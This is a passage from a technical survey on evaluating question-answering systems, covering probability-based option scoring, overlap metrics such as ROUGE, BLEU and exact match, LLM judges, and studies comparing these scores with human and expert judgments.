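In most of these experiments, judges rated the writing quality of stories, web pages and news. A few studies have examined whether probable answers to questions are correct. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that, for a given model and dataset, answers with higher probability were more often right. The link was unreliable between answers to the same question, unless the model was already accurate enough at the task, and it generally did not hold between methods of generating answers. A high probability is therefore some evidence of which questions a model has answered correctly, but not of which method gives the best answers.

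*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested a rule that marks an answer to a mathematics or common-sense question as correct if its log-probability is above a threshold. The paper measured the rule's accuracy against an LLM judge's marks. Accuracy rose quickly as the threshold increased to −2.5, changed little between −2.5 and −1.0, and fell above −1.0 because the rule rejected many correct answers. Probability was more useful for discarding bad answers than for picking the best one.

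Training on human preferences may further weaken the link between probability and quality. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* argues that, in models tuned this way, quality tends to fall as probability rises. Researchers in this area often measure quality with a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, so the result depends partly on how well the program predicts them.

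### Overlap without an answer

Text that doesn't answer the question can also get a higher overlap score than a correct answer. The question "Why does ice float on water?" shares "ice" and "water" with the reference answer. A system that repeated the question would get a ROUGE-L of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the correct explanation about water expanding.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found the same effect in a real benchmark, ELI5, which contains questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has about 12 human answers on average, and a system's ROUGE-L is its highest score against any of them. They built a system that led the public leaderboard, then compared its score with the scores of several answers produced without any real attempt to address the question. The table shows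 ROUGE-L multiplied by 100 on the validation questions.

| Answer | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| RAG, a system that looks up Wikipedia passages | 16.1 |
| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system that looks up passages | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The human answer that best matches another human answer | 26.2 |
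| The best-scoring answer to any of seven similar training questions | 28.5 |

A random answer to a different question scored as well as RAG, and copying the question beat both earlier systems. On the hidden test set, however, copying scored 16.9, below BART + DPR (17.4) but above RAG (14.1). The random answer probably scores well because it shares the forum's usual style, and the copied question contains names and terms that a good answer is likely to use. The last row of the table is an upper limit, because choosing that answer requires knowing its score in advance.

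Krishna and colleagues' system also scored higher than the longest human answer, 24.4 to 21.2. When volunteers chose which answered the question better, 68% preferred the human answer, 14% preferred the system's and 18% had no preference. With a setting that made the system's word choices more varied, 72% preferred the human answer and 17% the system's. A smaller number of volunteers also compared coherence and factual accuracy. In the first comparison, 71% found the human answer more coherent and 7% the system's, while 76% found the human answer more factually correct and 2% the system's. Volunteers reported that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but one eventually wandered off the subject.

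Length explains part of the system's high score. Its answers averaged 187 tokens. When Krishna and colleagues kept only the first tenth, about 18 tokens, the answers scored 17.4, which is above RAG's full answers. The first half scored 23.4 and the complete answers 24.4. Repeating the first tenth to the original length raised its score only to 18.2, so additional text helped more when it contained new words.

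Predictable word choice also raised the system's ROUGE-L score. The system used nucleus sampling, which draws from a smaller set of likely tokens when its threshold is lower. It scored 23.2 on the test set at a threshold of 0.6 and 21.5 at 0.9. When volunteers compared answers from the two settings, 41% thought the more predictable answers addressed the question better, against 30% for the more varied ones. But 50% found the varied answers more coherent, against 27% for the predictable ones. Choosing the threshold by ROUGE-L would therefore have made the answers somewhat more relevant but less coherent.

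Some features of the test make the human answers look worse than they are. Reddit users can read earlier answers before writing their own, so they may deliberately add something different, which lowers the overlap between human answers. Each human answer is also scored only against the other human answers to that question, while a system's answer is scored against all the human answers. The system therefore has one more reference to match. Lin's original ROUGE software removes this advantage by leaving out one reference at a time.

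The human preferences have limits too. Most of the 20 volunteers were computer science graduate students, who often didn't know the subjects well enough to check the facts, and they spent about two minutes on each pair. Even so, the gap between human and system answers was very large.

Krishna and colleagues say good answers score low because the texts are long and many replies are acceptable. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many plausible answers, often built on different analogies, so two good ones may share few words beyond very common ones.

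## Closed questions: when matching the reference works

A closed question has so few acceptable answers that test writers can list most of them in advance. Comparing a system's answer with a reference can therefore work much better than it does for an open-ended question such as "What causes traffic?". On multiple-choice tests, researchers report accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly. On short-answer tests, the system writes a name, a date or a phrase, and a program compares it with one or more references.

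### Choosing an option by probability

Many multiple-choice tests score a model without having it write an answer. The testing software places each option after the question, adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. *Metrics*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, documents this rule under the name "acc" for a widely used open-source testing program. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the leaderboard, a public ranking of models, was a wrapper around the same program.

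Adding up log-probabilities puts long options at a disadvantage, as it does long texts. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes the usual corrections. Dividing by the number of tokens selects the option with the lowest perplexity, but the result depends on the tokeniser, so EleutherAI's program doesn't report it. The program's "acc_norm" divides by the option's length, which is in bytes in the older explanation and in characters in the current documentation. Another correction subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, to measure how much the question made the option more likely.

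Suppose a test offers three explanations of why ice floats, and a model gives them these log-probabilities.

| Option | With the question | Per character | Without the question | Gain from the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It is cold" (wrong) | −4 | −0.40 | −5 | 1 |
| "Its density is lower" (right) | −6 | −0.30 | −10 | 4 |
| "It contains trapped bubbles of air" (wrong) | −8.5 | −0.25 | −11 | 2.5 |

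The plain total selects the shortest option, the score per character selects the longest, and only the gain from the question selects the right one. With only the first two options, dividing by length would have fixed the plain total's error. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects like this on real benchmarks. His alternative calculates the probability of each option under an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. It showed less length bias than either standard rule and needs no extra runs of the model.

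### When several wordings compete

Wording causes problems as well as length, because a model spreads its probability over every possible string, including good answers that the test doesn't list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may correctly favour a bath but put most of its probability on "bathtub", leaving so little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" wins. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the right option read "U.S. of A."

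Holtzman and colleagues proposed the correction that scores an answer by how much the question raises its probability, since a rare phrase is improbable with or without the question. They tested the scoring rules on 16 sets of questions with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Theirs was best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model, but there were clear exceptions. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on four tests.

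| Test | Highest total | Highest average per token | Largest gain from the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

With the same model throughout, changing the scoring rule moves accuracy on OpenBookQA by 25 points. Many of HellaSwag's wrong options are strange text even without the question, so an option's probability without the question is useful evidence, and the correction discards this evidence. In ARC Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, which favours the plain total.

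To check that competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test about causes and effects. In the original form, the model is given "The bar closed because" and scores "it was crowded" against "it was 3 AM". Changing the right option to "it was 3:30 AM", which is just as good an answer, lowered its log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 50 times less likely. In the reversed form, the model is given "It was 3 AM so" and scores "the bar closed", and the log-probability was about −12 with either time. Competition can clearly distort the scores of single answers, but its effect on overall accuracy is less certain, because reversing the test raised the accuracy of the plain total for only four of the eight models.

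Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition can change the choice only when the probability left for strings other than the answer options is at least as large as the gap between the two leading options. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains for all other strings. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that option would reach just 0.45 and still lose.

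Listing the options in the prompt, along with even one solved example, ruled out any effect of competition in most cases. With two examples and models tuned to follow instructions, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets. Accuracy didn't always rise, though, and it fell substantially for two models trained only to predict text. For models that benefited from seeing the options, subtracting an answer's probability without the question generally lowered accuracy, so Holtzman and colleagues' correction is less useful for current assistants than it was for GPT-3.

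Many tests now list the options with letters and compare only the probabilities of the letters, which are all the same length and have no synonyms. This format also lets the model compare the options with one another, which it can't do when the software scores each option separately. That comparison is necessary when one option is "all of the above".

### Exact match, F1 and recall

For short free answers the usual scores are exact match and F1, as Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to any of the references and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, using the same formula as the F1 version of ROUGE-1, and the answer receives its highest score against any reference. Before computing either score, the scoring program converts both texts to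 lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

The table shows scores for four answers about Australia against the reference "Canberra". In the last column, the reference is the full sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

| Answer | Exact match | F1 | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 recall, full-sentence reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra" (right) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
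| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (right) | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" (wrong) | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

On the first three answers, recall against the bare reference matches a human marker's judgement every time, but recall against the full-sentence reference scores the Sydney sentence higher than the correct one-word answer. Exact match gives a correct sentence 0 because it contains extra words.

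Recall fails on the fourth answer, because any text that mentions Canberra gets a recall of 1, even if it denies that Canberra is the capital. F1 doesn't solve the problem, because the fourth answer and the correct sentence both score 0.33.

The reference can also be the wrong kind of text. In *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant*, Lovin (2025) built a system that answers questions about sustainability reporting standards, and used BLEU and ROUGE-L to compare its free-text answers with the passage of the standards that contained the information. Lovin didn't do this for multiple-choice answers, because a correct "All of the above" doesn't appear in the passage and would score at or near 0. With the answer key as the reference, "All of the above" would match exactly, but a correct answer that listed all the items instead would not.

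### How often string matching rejects right answers

Kamalloo and colleagues compared exact match with human judgment on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google searches with short reference answers. Two of them judged 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems, using a search engine and without knowing which system wrote each answer. A third settled their 202 disagreements. The table shows four of the systems.

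| System | Exact match | F1 | Correct according to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR, which copies answers from retrieved passages | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| EMDR², which writes answers from retrieved passages | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |

Across the 12 systems, human-judged accuracy was on average 24 points higher than exact match. The gap was about 18 points for the ten systems that looked up passages. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered from memory, it was 59 points without examples in the prompt and 42 points with them. The examples raised exact match by 21 points but human-judged accuracy by only four, probably because they helped the model learn the expected format.

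Exact match also ranked the systems badly. Its Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.23, compared with 0.37 for F1. People ranked InstructGPT with examples first, while exact match ranked it second to last.

Exact match rejected 493 answers that people accepted. More than half of these meant the same as a reference, such as "s block" for "s-block" or a full sentence about Michael Jordan's return to the NBA for "1995". Others were correct but missing from the reference list, such as "Jicheng" as a former name for Beijing when the reference was "Peking". References written as patterns that accept several spellings catch many of the simpler cases. Matching by similar meaning is not always reliable. Kamalloo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Anthony Chen and colleagues in which BERTScore, a metric that compares words by their representations in a language model, correlated poorly with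 human judgements of answers.

An LLM judge came much closer to the human ranking, with a tau of 0.75, but it made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. InstructGPT, prompted without examples, gave 86 answers that people marked wrong, and 47 of them contained claims that the annotators could not trace to any evidence. When InstructGPT acted as the judge, it accepted 30 of those 47 answers, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

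String matching is more reliable on some datasets than others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared it with human judgments of five systems on two datasets. On Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, GPT-4's accuracy was 61.8% by string matching and 80.3% by human judgment, and the two methods ranked the systems differently. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, they ranked all five systems in the same order, and string matching underestimated accuracy by at most five points. Natural Questions consists of search engine queries, which are often vague and may have several acceptable answers, whereas a quiz question usually has one.

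### Shortening the answer first

If extra words are the main problem, a program can remove them before matching. Rahnamoun and Shamsfard (2025), in *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges*, tested this on 250 questions from each of the same two datasets, reusing the five systems' answers and the human verdicts from 2023. A small language model extracted the short answer from each full one, for example "Argentina" from a sentence about the 1990 World Cup final. They counted any score of 0.5 or more as "correct" and measured how often these results agreed with the human verdicts on the full answers.

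| Method | Natural Questions, full answer | Natural Questions, shortened | TriviaQA, full answer | TriviaQA, shortened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 38% | 67% | 21% | 82% |
| BLEU | 36% | 57% | 20% | 64% |
| ROUGE-L | 42% | 72% | 29% | 56% |
| Word recall | 81% | 82% | 59% | 93% |
| GPT-4o as judge, shown the reference | 84% | 83% | 96% | 96% |

A program that accepted every answer would agree with people about 72% of the time on Natural Questions and 79% on TriviaQA, since people marked roughly those shares of answers correct in the 2023 data. Exact match agrees with people on 21% of full TriviaQA answers, no better than rejecting everything. Even on shortened answers, ROUGE-L is no better than accepting everything on Natural Questions and much worse on TriviaQA. Word recall does well on shortened TriviaQA answers, with 93% agreement, only three points behind the LLM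 judge.

Almost all the errors of exact match after shortening were correct answers marked wrong. When the shortened answer matched the reference, people had marked the full answer correct in practically every case. When it didn't match, people agreed that the answer was wrong only 47% of the time on Natural Questions and 49% on TriviaQA, so a mismatch is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

Rahnamoun and Shamsfard accepted every answer that passed exact match or BLEU and sent only the rest to other metrics. The first step accepted 40% of the Natural Questions answers with 99% accuracy, and 66% of the TriviaQA answers with 100% accuracy. They judged the remaining answers by combining the votes of recall and two LLM judges. Overall agreement with people reached 87% on Natural Questions and 97% on TriviaQA.

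Shortening answers helps only if the correct answer contains the reference's wording, which Rahnamoun and Shamsfard say was mostly true of their data. It could also hide an error, since a program that extracted "Canberra" from "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" would turn a wrong answer into a perfect match. The answers came from systems available in 2023, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer ones.

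### When overlap is a fair measure of correctness

Overlap follows correctness best when the reference contains only the words that make an answer right. Lovin reports that correct answers to short factual questions score above 0.9 on both BLEU and ROUGE-L. But ROUGE-L barely distinguished a right answer from a wrong one on a two-part question from the same project, which asked for the category of a fuel-economy metric and the formula for calculating it. One model gave the right category, "Quantitative", and scored 0.77. Another gave a reference code instead of the category and scored 0.75. Both copied the long formula correctly, and the formula supplied nearly all the matching words. Splitting the question in two, with "Quantitative" as the whole reference for the first part, would have separated the answers completely.

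Matching also requires that the right answer have few alternative wordings, or that the references cover them. Names of people and places often meet this condition, but a date may not, because a person may reasonably accept "the 16th century" where the reference is "1524". If the list of references is incomplete, a correct answer may get a low score.

Finally, the systems under comparison should answer in a similar form. Exact match lowered DPR's score by 13 points and that of InstructGPT without examples by 59, so their scores mostly reflected how briefly each one answered. Researchers can reduce this difference by asking every system for only the answer, or by extracting the answer from each response. EleutherAI's testing program runs such extraction steps, which *Concepts & Architecture* calls filters, before it computes the metric. Two papers that use different filters may therefore report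 different exact-match scores for the same answers.

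## Open-ended questions: do the scores follow readers' choices?

The usual argument against using BLEU, ROUGE and TER on open-ended questions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An open-ended question has many good answers, which differ in wording and often in content.
2. A reference shows only one of them.
3. BLEU, ROUGE and TER measure only how close an answer is to its reference.
4. A long distance from the reference is therefore weak evidence that an answer is bad.

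The conclusion is about answers with poor scores, but a good score isn't reliable evidence of a good answer either, as the false claim about ice showed.

Weak evidence about each answer can still be enough to rank whole systems, because errors tend to average out over many answers. This works only if good answers are, on average, closer to the reference than bad ones. Researchers have tested this most often for ROUGE, less often for BLEU and apparently never for TER.

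### How far good answers differ

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) used medical questions with several reference answers written by professionals. In one experiment, the questions came from patients with wounds, and three doctors answered each one. The researchers scored one doctor's answer against the other two, as if a system had written it, and scored answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, against all three. The human figures in the table are the shares of answers that experts found acceptable.

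| | A doctor's answer | GPT-4o's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU, English | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L, English | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Human experts, English | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| BLEU, Chinese | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Human experts, Chinese | 0.98 | 0.66 |

Doctors accepted nearly all of one another's answers to wound-care questions, yet those answers shared so little wording that their BLEU in English was about 0.05. A system with a BLEU of 0.05 on such questions could therefore be as good as a doctor or far worse. Wound care is a fairly narrow subject, so good answers to broader questions probably differ more.

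GPT-4o's answers scored higher than the doctors' on every overlap metric, but experts rated them lower. Some of GPT-4o's advantage in overlap comes from the study design, because its answers were compared with three references and each doctor's with only two. In Chinese, the ROUGE-L gap is probably too large for one extra reference to explain.

### Experts' choices between long-form answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, compared 12 automatic metrics with experts' choices between pairs of answers. They hired 13 experts in seven fields, from biology to law, and gave them 140 questions from two Reddit forums, each with two answers. In 75 of the pairs, one answer was a popular human reply and the other came from GPT-3. In the other 65, both answers were human and one had more upvotes. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes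 on each question, chose the better answer and explained why, giving 260 judgements in total.

On average, the experts preferred GPT-3's answer 61.8% of the time, but this ranged from 24% in history to 90% in economics and law. They often disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. When comparing two explanations of how a loudspeaker can produce several frequencies at once, one physicist chose the more accurate answer, and another chose the answer that compared sound with ocean waves, because it was easier to follow. Xu and colleagues argue that neither was mistaken, since they valued different qualities.

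Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times in a sample of 50 explanations, while non-experts mentioned it 20 times in 50 explanations from an earlier study. Completeness decided the choice 12 times for the experts and six times for the non-experts.

Xu and colleagues added earlier human comparisons from the study by Krishna and colleagues, in which volunteers had mostly preferred human answers to those of a system with a higher ROUGE-L, and from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. Altogether they had 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, 854 of coherence and 469 of factual accuracy. They calculated each answer's ROUGE-L against the other human answers to the same question and kept the highest score. The table gives pairwise accuracy on overall quality.

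| Rule for choosing | Experts | WebGPT, human v. model | WebGPT, model v. model | Krishna, human v. model | Krishna, model v. model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better ROUGE-L | 58% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 52% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 60% | 48% | 51% | 28% | 52% |
| Longer answer | 68% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 48% |
| Model trained on human choices | 67% | 62% | 59% | 60% | 62% |
| Always the human answer | – | 61% | – | 81% | – |

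ROUGE-L did best of the metrics on the expert pairs, but its 58% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The figure comes from only 109 pairs, because the history questions had no second answer to serve as a reference, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 67%. Choosing the longer answer reached 68%. Two experts agreed on about 80% of pairs, so a better metric could score much higher than ROUGE-L did.

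Length is not a dependable substitute, since the length rule's accuracy fell to 48% on one dataset. Training on human choices helped only a little. Longformer, the small model in the table, learned from about 9,000 such choices between WebGPT answers and still did no better than the length rule on the expert pairs.

Asking about one quality at a time did not rescue ROUGE-L or perplexity either.

| Rule for choosing | Coherence, WebGPT, human v. model | Coherence, Krishna, human v. model | Coherence, Krishna, model v. model | Accuracy, WebGPT, human v. model | Accuracy, Krishna, human v. model | Accuracy, Krishna, model v. model |
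| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better ROUGE-L | 54% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 46% | 21% | 34% | 47% | 19% | 44% |
| Longer answer | 38% | 62% | 49% | 57% | 68% | 57% |
| Always the human answer | 70% | 87% | – | 52% | 95% | – |

Two other metrics each did better on a single quality. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against source documents, agreed with 69% of the judgements of factual accuracy on WebGPT answers, the only ones that came with documents. Self-BLEU, which here compared the sentences of an answer with one another, agreed with 59% to 64% of the coherence judgements. Wording shared within an answer may therefore indicate coherence better than wording shared with a reference, although always choosing the human answer, where there was one, worked better still.

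### Perplexity far below chance

Random guessing on 419 pairs would give an accuracy between 45% and 55% about 19 times out of 20, so 28% is too low to be chance. Perplexity systematically favored the answer that people had rejected.

Xu and colleagues do not state whether they counted lower or higher perplexity as better, but their results fit the usual convention that lower is better. When Krishna and colleagues' volunteers compared two machine-written answers, they usually found the more varied one more coherent. A rule that always chose the more predictable answer would therefore have matched their choice in about 35% of the comparisons where they had a preference. Perplexity's accuracy on coherence for pairs of machine-written answers was 34%.

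If that reading is correct, perplexity was mostly separating machine text from human text. Volunteers judged the human answer more accurate in 95% of Krishna and colleagues' human–model pairs. Perplexity matched their choice in only 19% of the pairs, so the machine's answer must have been easier for GPT-2 to predict in at least three-quarters of them.

Reversing the rule to prefer the less predictable answer would not make perplexity a good metric. Its accuracy would rise from 28% to 72% on these pairs but fall from 60% to 40% on the expert pairs. The difference probably comes from the systems that wrote the answers. Experts often liked GPT-3's answers, so preferring predictable text helped on the expert pairs. Developers can't know which way to read the score unless they already know whether the predictable answers are the good ones.

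### Would better references repair the scores?

Reddit replies used as references can be incomplete, opinionated or wrong, so ROUGE's poor results may be due to the references rather than the method. ROUGE might do better with a complete reference checked by an expert, or with several references.

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these remedies with a benchmark of 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. The Chinese questions come from exam papers, with the setters' model answers as references. The English ones come from Reddit, with the top-ranked reply as the reference. Two reviewers checked whether each reference contained everything needed to answer the question, and the researchers discarded any that either reviewer rejected.

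Human judges then compared two answers by how much of the reference's key information each one contained, with ties allowed. Two judges assessed each comparison, and their Cohen's kappa was about 0.65. This design should suit ROUGE, because the judges were also rating closeness to the reference. To measure how well a person could do, Fan and colleagues asked three more annotators, all with doctorates, to repeat the task.

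| Judge | English | Chinese | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Longer answer | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

The best automatic judge in the main comparison was o1-mini, and GPT-5 reached 62.5% accuracy in an additional test. Ties do not explain ROUGE-1's low score, since leaving them out raised its accuracy only to 55.7%, while o1-mini's rose to 65.8%.

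The annotators' results show that the references contained enough information to choose between most pairs of answers. A more complete reference would therefore not have solved ROUGE's problem, which is that it matches words rather than information. Fan and colleagues point out that two long answers on the same subject share many words with the reference whether or not they contain its key points.

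The benchmark is deliberately hard, which limits how far this result extends. The researchers paired human answers that had similar marks or upvotes, and took machine answers from two models of similar ability. They also had GPT-4o tidy up the human answers, which changed the wording that ROUGE counts. They checked 100 rewritten answers and found a new key point in only one, so the rewriting seems to have preserved the meaning. ROUGE-1 might do better on pairs with a larger difference in quality or on unedited text.

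The other remedy is to use several references. Yim and colleagues did so for most of their English questions, using answers from doctors, and compared the metrics with experts' ratings of overall quality. They used deltaBLEU, a version of BLEU designed for tasks in which the references differ a lot. The table shows the Spearman correlations between the metrics and the ratings.

| Questions | BLEU | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
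| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin conditions, with photographs | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| General health | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Wounds, with photographs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The overlap scores were only weakly related to quality, even with expert references. Freitag and colleagues similarly found that in translation, additional references did not bring BLEU closer to human judgments.

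References helped the LLM judges more. Yim and colleagues varied the number given to each judge, and the next table shows the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with the experts.

| References shown | Wounds, GPT-4o | Wounds, Gemini | Skin, GPT-4o | Skin, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Two | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
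| Three | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Each additional reference helped for wounds, but for skin conditions the first one made a large difference and the rest made almost none. Yim and colleagues suspect this is because the skin references vary too much. The objection about references is therefore partly right, since a good reference does improve evaluation if the judge can recognise the same content in other words.

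### Where overlap carried a signal

If the many-answers argument is right, overlap should work better when a question allows fewer acceptable answers. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, tested three kinds of question. WikiEval contains factual questions about Wikipedia pages. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, each with several short answers that a full reply should include. ANTIQUE contains questions that people posted on Yahoo! Answers, such as requests for advice or reasons.

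Seven language models answered the questions, and people rated 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. GPT-4o judged the answers twice, once with a general prompt and once with more detailed criteria.

| Dataset | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o, general prompt | GPT-4o, detailed criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
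| WikiEval (factual) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ASQA (ambiguous factual) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE (open-ended) | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L followed human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did. On ANTIQUE, ROUGE-L hardly followed them at all, while GPT-4o followed them very well. These comparisons use the paper's overall figures, which are not simple averages of the seven models' results. The simple averages on ANTIQUE are 0.06 for ROUGE-L and 0.71 for GPT-4o with detailed criteria, so the contrast is still there.

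Exact match had a correlation of 0.41 on ASQA, far above ROUGE-L and almost equal to GPT-4o with the general prompt. It checks only whether the long answer contains the required short answers, so most of the wording doesn't affect it. A bare "Canberra" has the same advantage over a full sentence as a reference. The 4,158 ratings work out to one per answer for each quality, so the study doesn't measure how far a second person would have agreed.

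Overlap also did well in parts of the Chinese half of *MORQA*. ROUGE-2's Spearman correlation with an expert's ratings was 0.41 for skin conditions and 0.31 for general medical conversations, compared with 0.38 and 0.29 for GPT-4o. For wounds it was 0.17, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o. The expert rated how consistent each answer was with the references, which favours a metric that uses the same references. Yim and colleagues think the shorter Chinese answers also helped the older metrics in general.

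ROUGE-2 had a pairwise accuracy of 27% at choosing between two answers about skin conditions, against 54% for GPT-4o. The comparison put ROUGE-2 at a disadvantage because the researchers counted any score difference of less than 0.05 as a tie, and overlap scores for different answers often differ by less than that.

Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) studied much narrower questions in *Beyond BLEU*. They trained models on nearly 17,000 French question–answer pairs, each about one trait in a written description of a plant, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 of the resulting answers. Average scores were high on both the automatic measures (BLEU 51 and ROUGE-L 77, out of 100) and the expert's rating of accuracy (4.74 out of 5).

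Scores for single answers could still be badly misleading. One question asked for the colour of the hairs on the underside of a plant's leaflets, and the reference was "The hairs are white." The model's answer also described the hairs as dense and semi-erect. The expert gave it 5 for accuracy and completeness, but its BLEU was 1.7 and its ROUGE-L 22. Another question asked only about the base of the leaves, but the reference also described the tip. As a result, a correct answer about the base got a BLEU of 8.2 and a ROUGE-L of 47.

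These averages can't show that answers with higher overlap were better, and accuracy averaged 4.74, which leaves little variation for any metric to predict. The expert's ratings are more informative about fluency, which researchers often hope to measure with perplexity. Fluency had a Pearson correlation of only 0.35 with accuracy and 0.17 with completeness, so even a perfect measure of fluency would have accounted for only about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

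*Expert Versus Metric-Based Evaluation* (Balsamski, Kanclerz and colleagues, 2025) also compared average scores, using 113 questions from university applicants. For one of five systems, ROUGE's average of 0.47 was closer to the experts' 0.54 than the LLM judge's 0.70 was. That system had replied "I don't know" to 62 of the questions. This is very weak support for ROUGE, because a metric can match the experts' average and still misjudge most individual answers.

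In *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, Junqueira and Moreira (2026) found almost no relation between overlap scores and human ratings, which is an exception to the pattern. They had four models answer 50 questions from Pirá, a Portuguese dataset about the ocean and the Brazilian coast. Each answer had to be a short sentence based only on a supporting text, and overlap should do fairly well under these conditions.

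| Metric | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.12 | – |

These are Spearman correlations over 200 answers, so values between about −0.14 and 0.14 are indistinguishable from zero. Three native speakers rated each answer, with kappas between pairs of raters from 0.13 to 0.50. The correlations may be low partly because the raters often disagreed and gave most answers ratings near the top of the scale.

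Answer length explains some of the remaining disagreement between the scores and the raters. Sabiá-3, a model built for Portuguese, often ignored the instruction to be brief. Its ROUGE-L was the lowest of the four models, at 0.39 against 0.50 for GPT-4o, but the raters gave it the highest marks for completeness, 4.70 against 3.95. ROUGE-L penalised extra detail that the raters liked. A researcher who cared about following instructions might prefer ROUGE-L's ranking here, but ROUGE-L doesn't take the instruction into account and would have penalised the longer answers without it.

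### How LLM judges compare on long-form answers

On open-ended questions, LLM judges have mostly matched readers' choices better than overlap scores have, but still much less well than people do. In an early trial, Xu and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model 49 pairs of answers on which all the experts had agreed. It made the same choice as the experts on about 82% of them, from 62% in physics to 100% in history. Unanimous pairs are presumably easier to judge than average.

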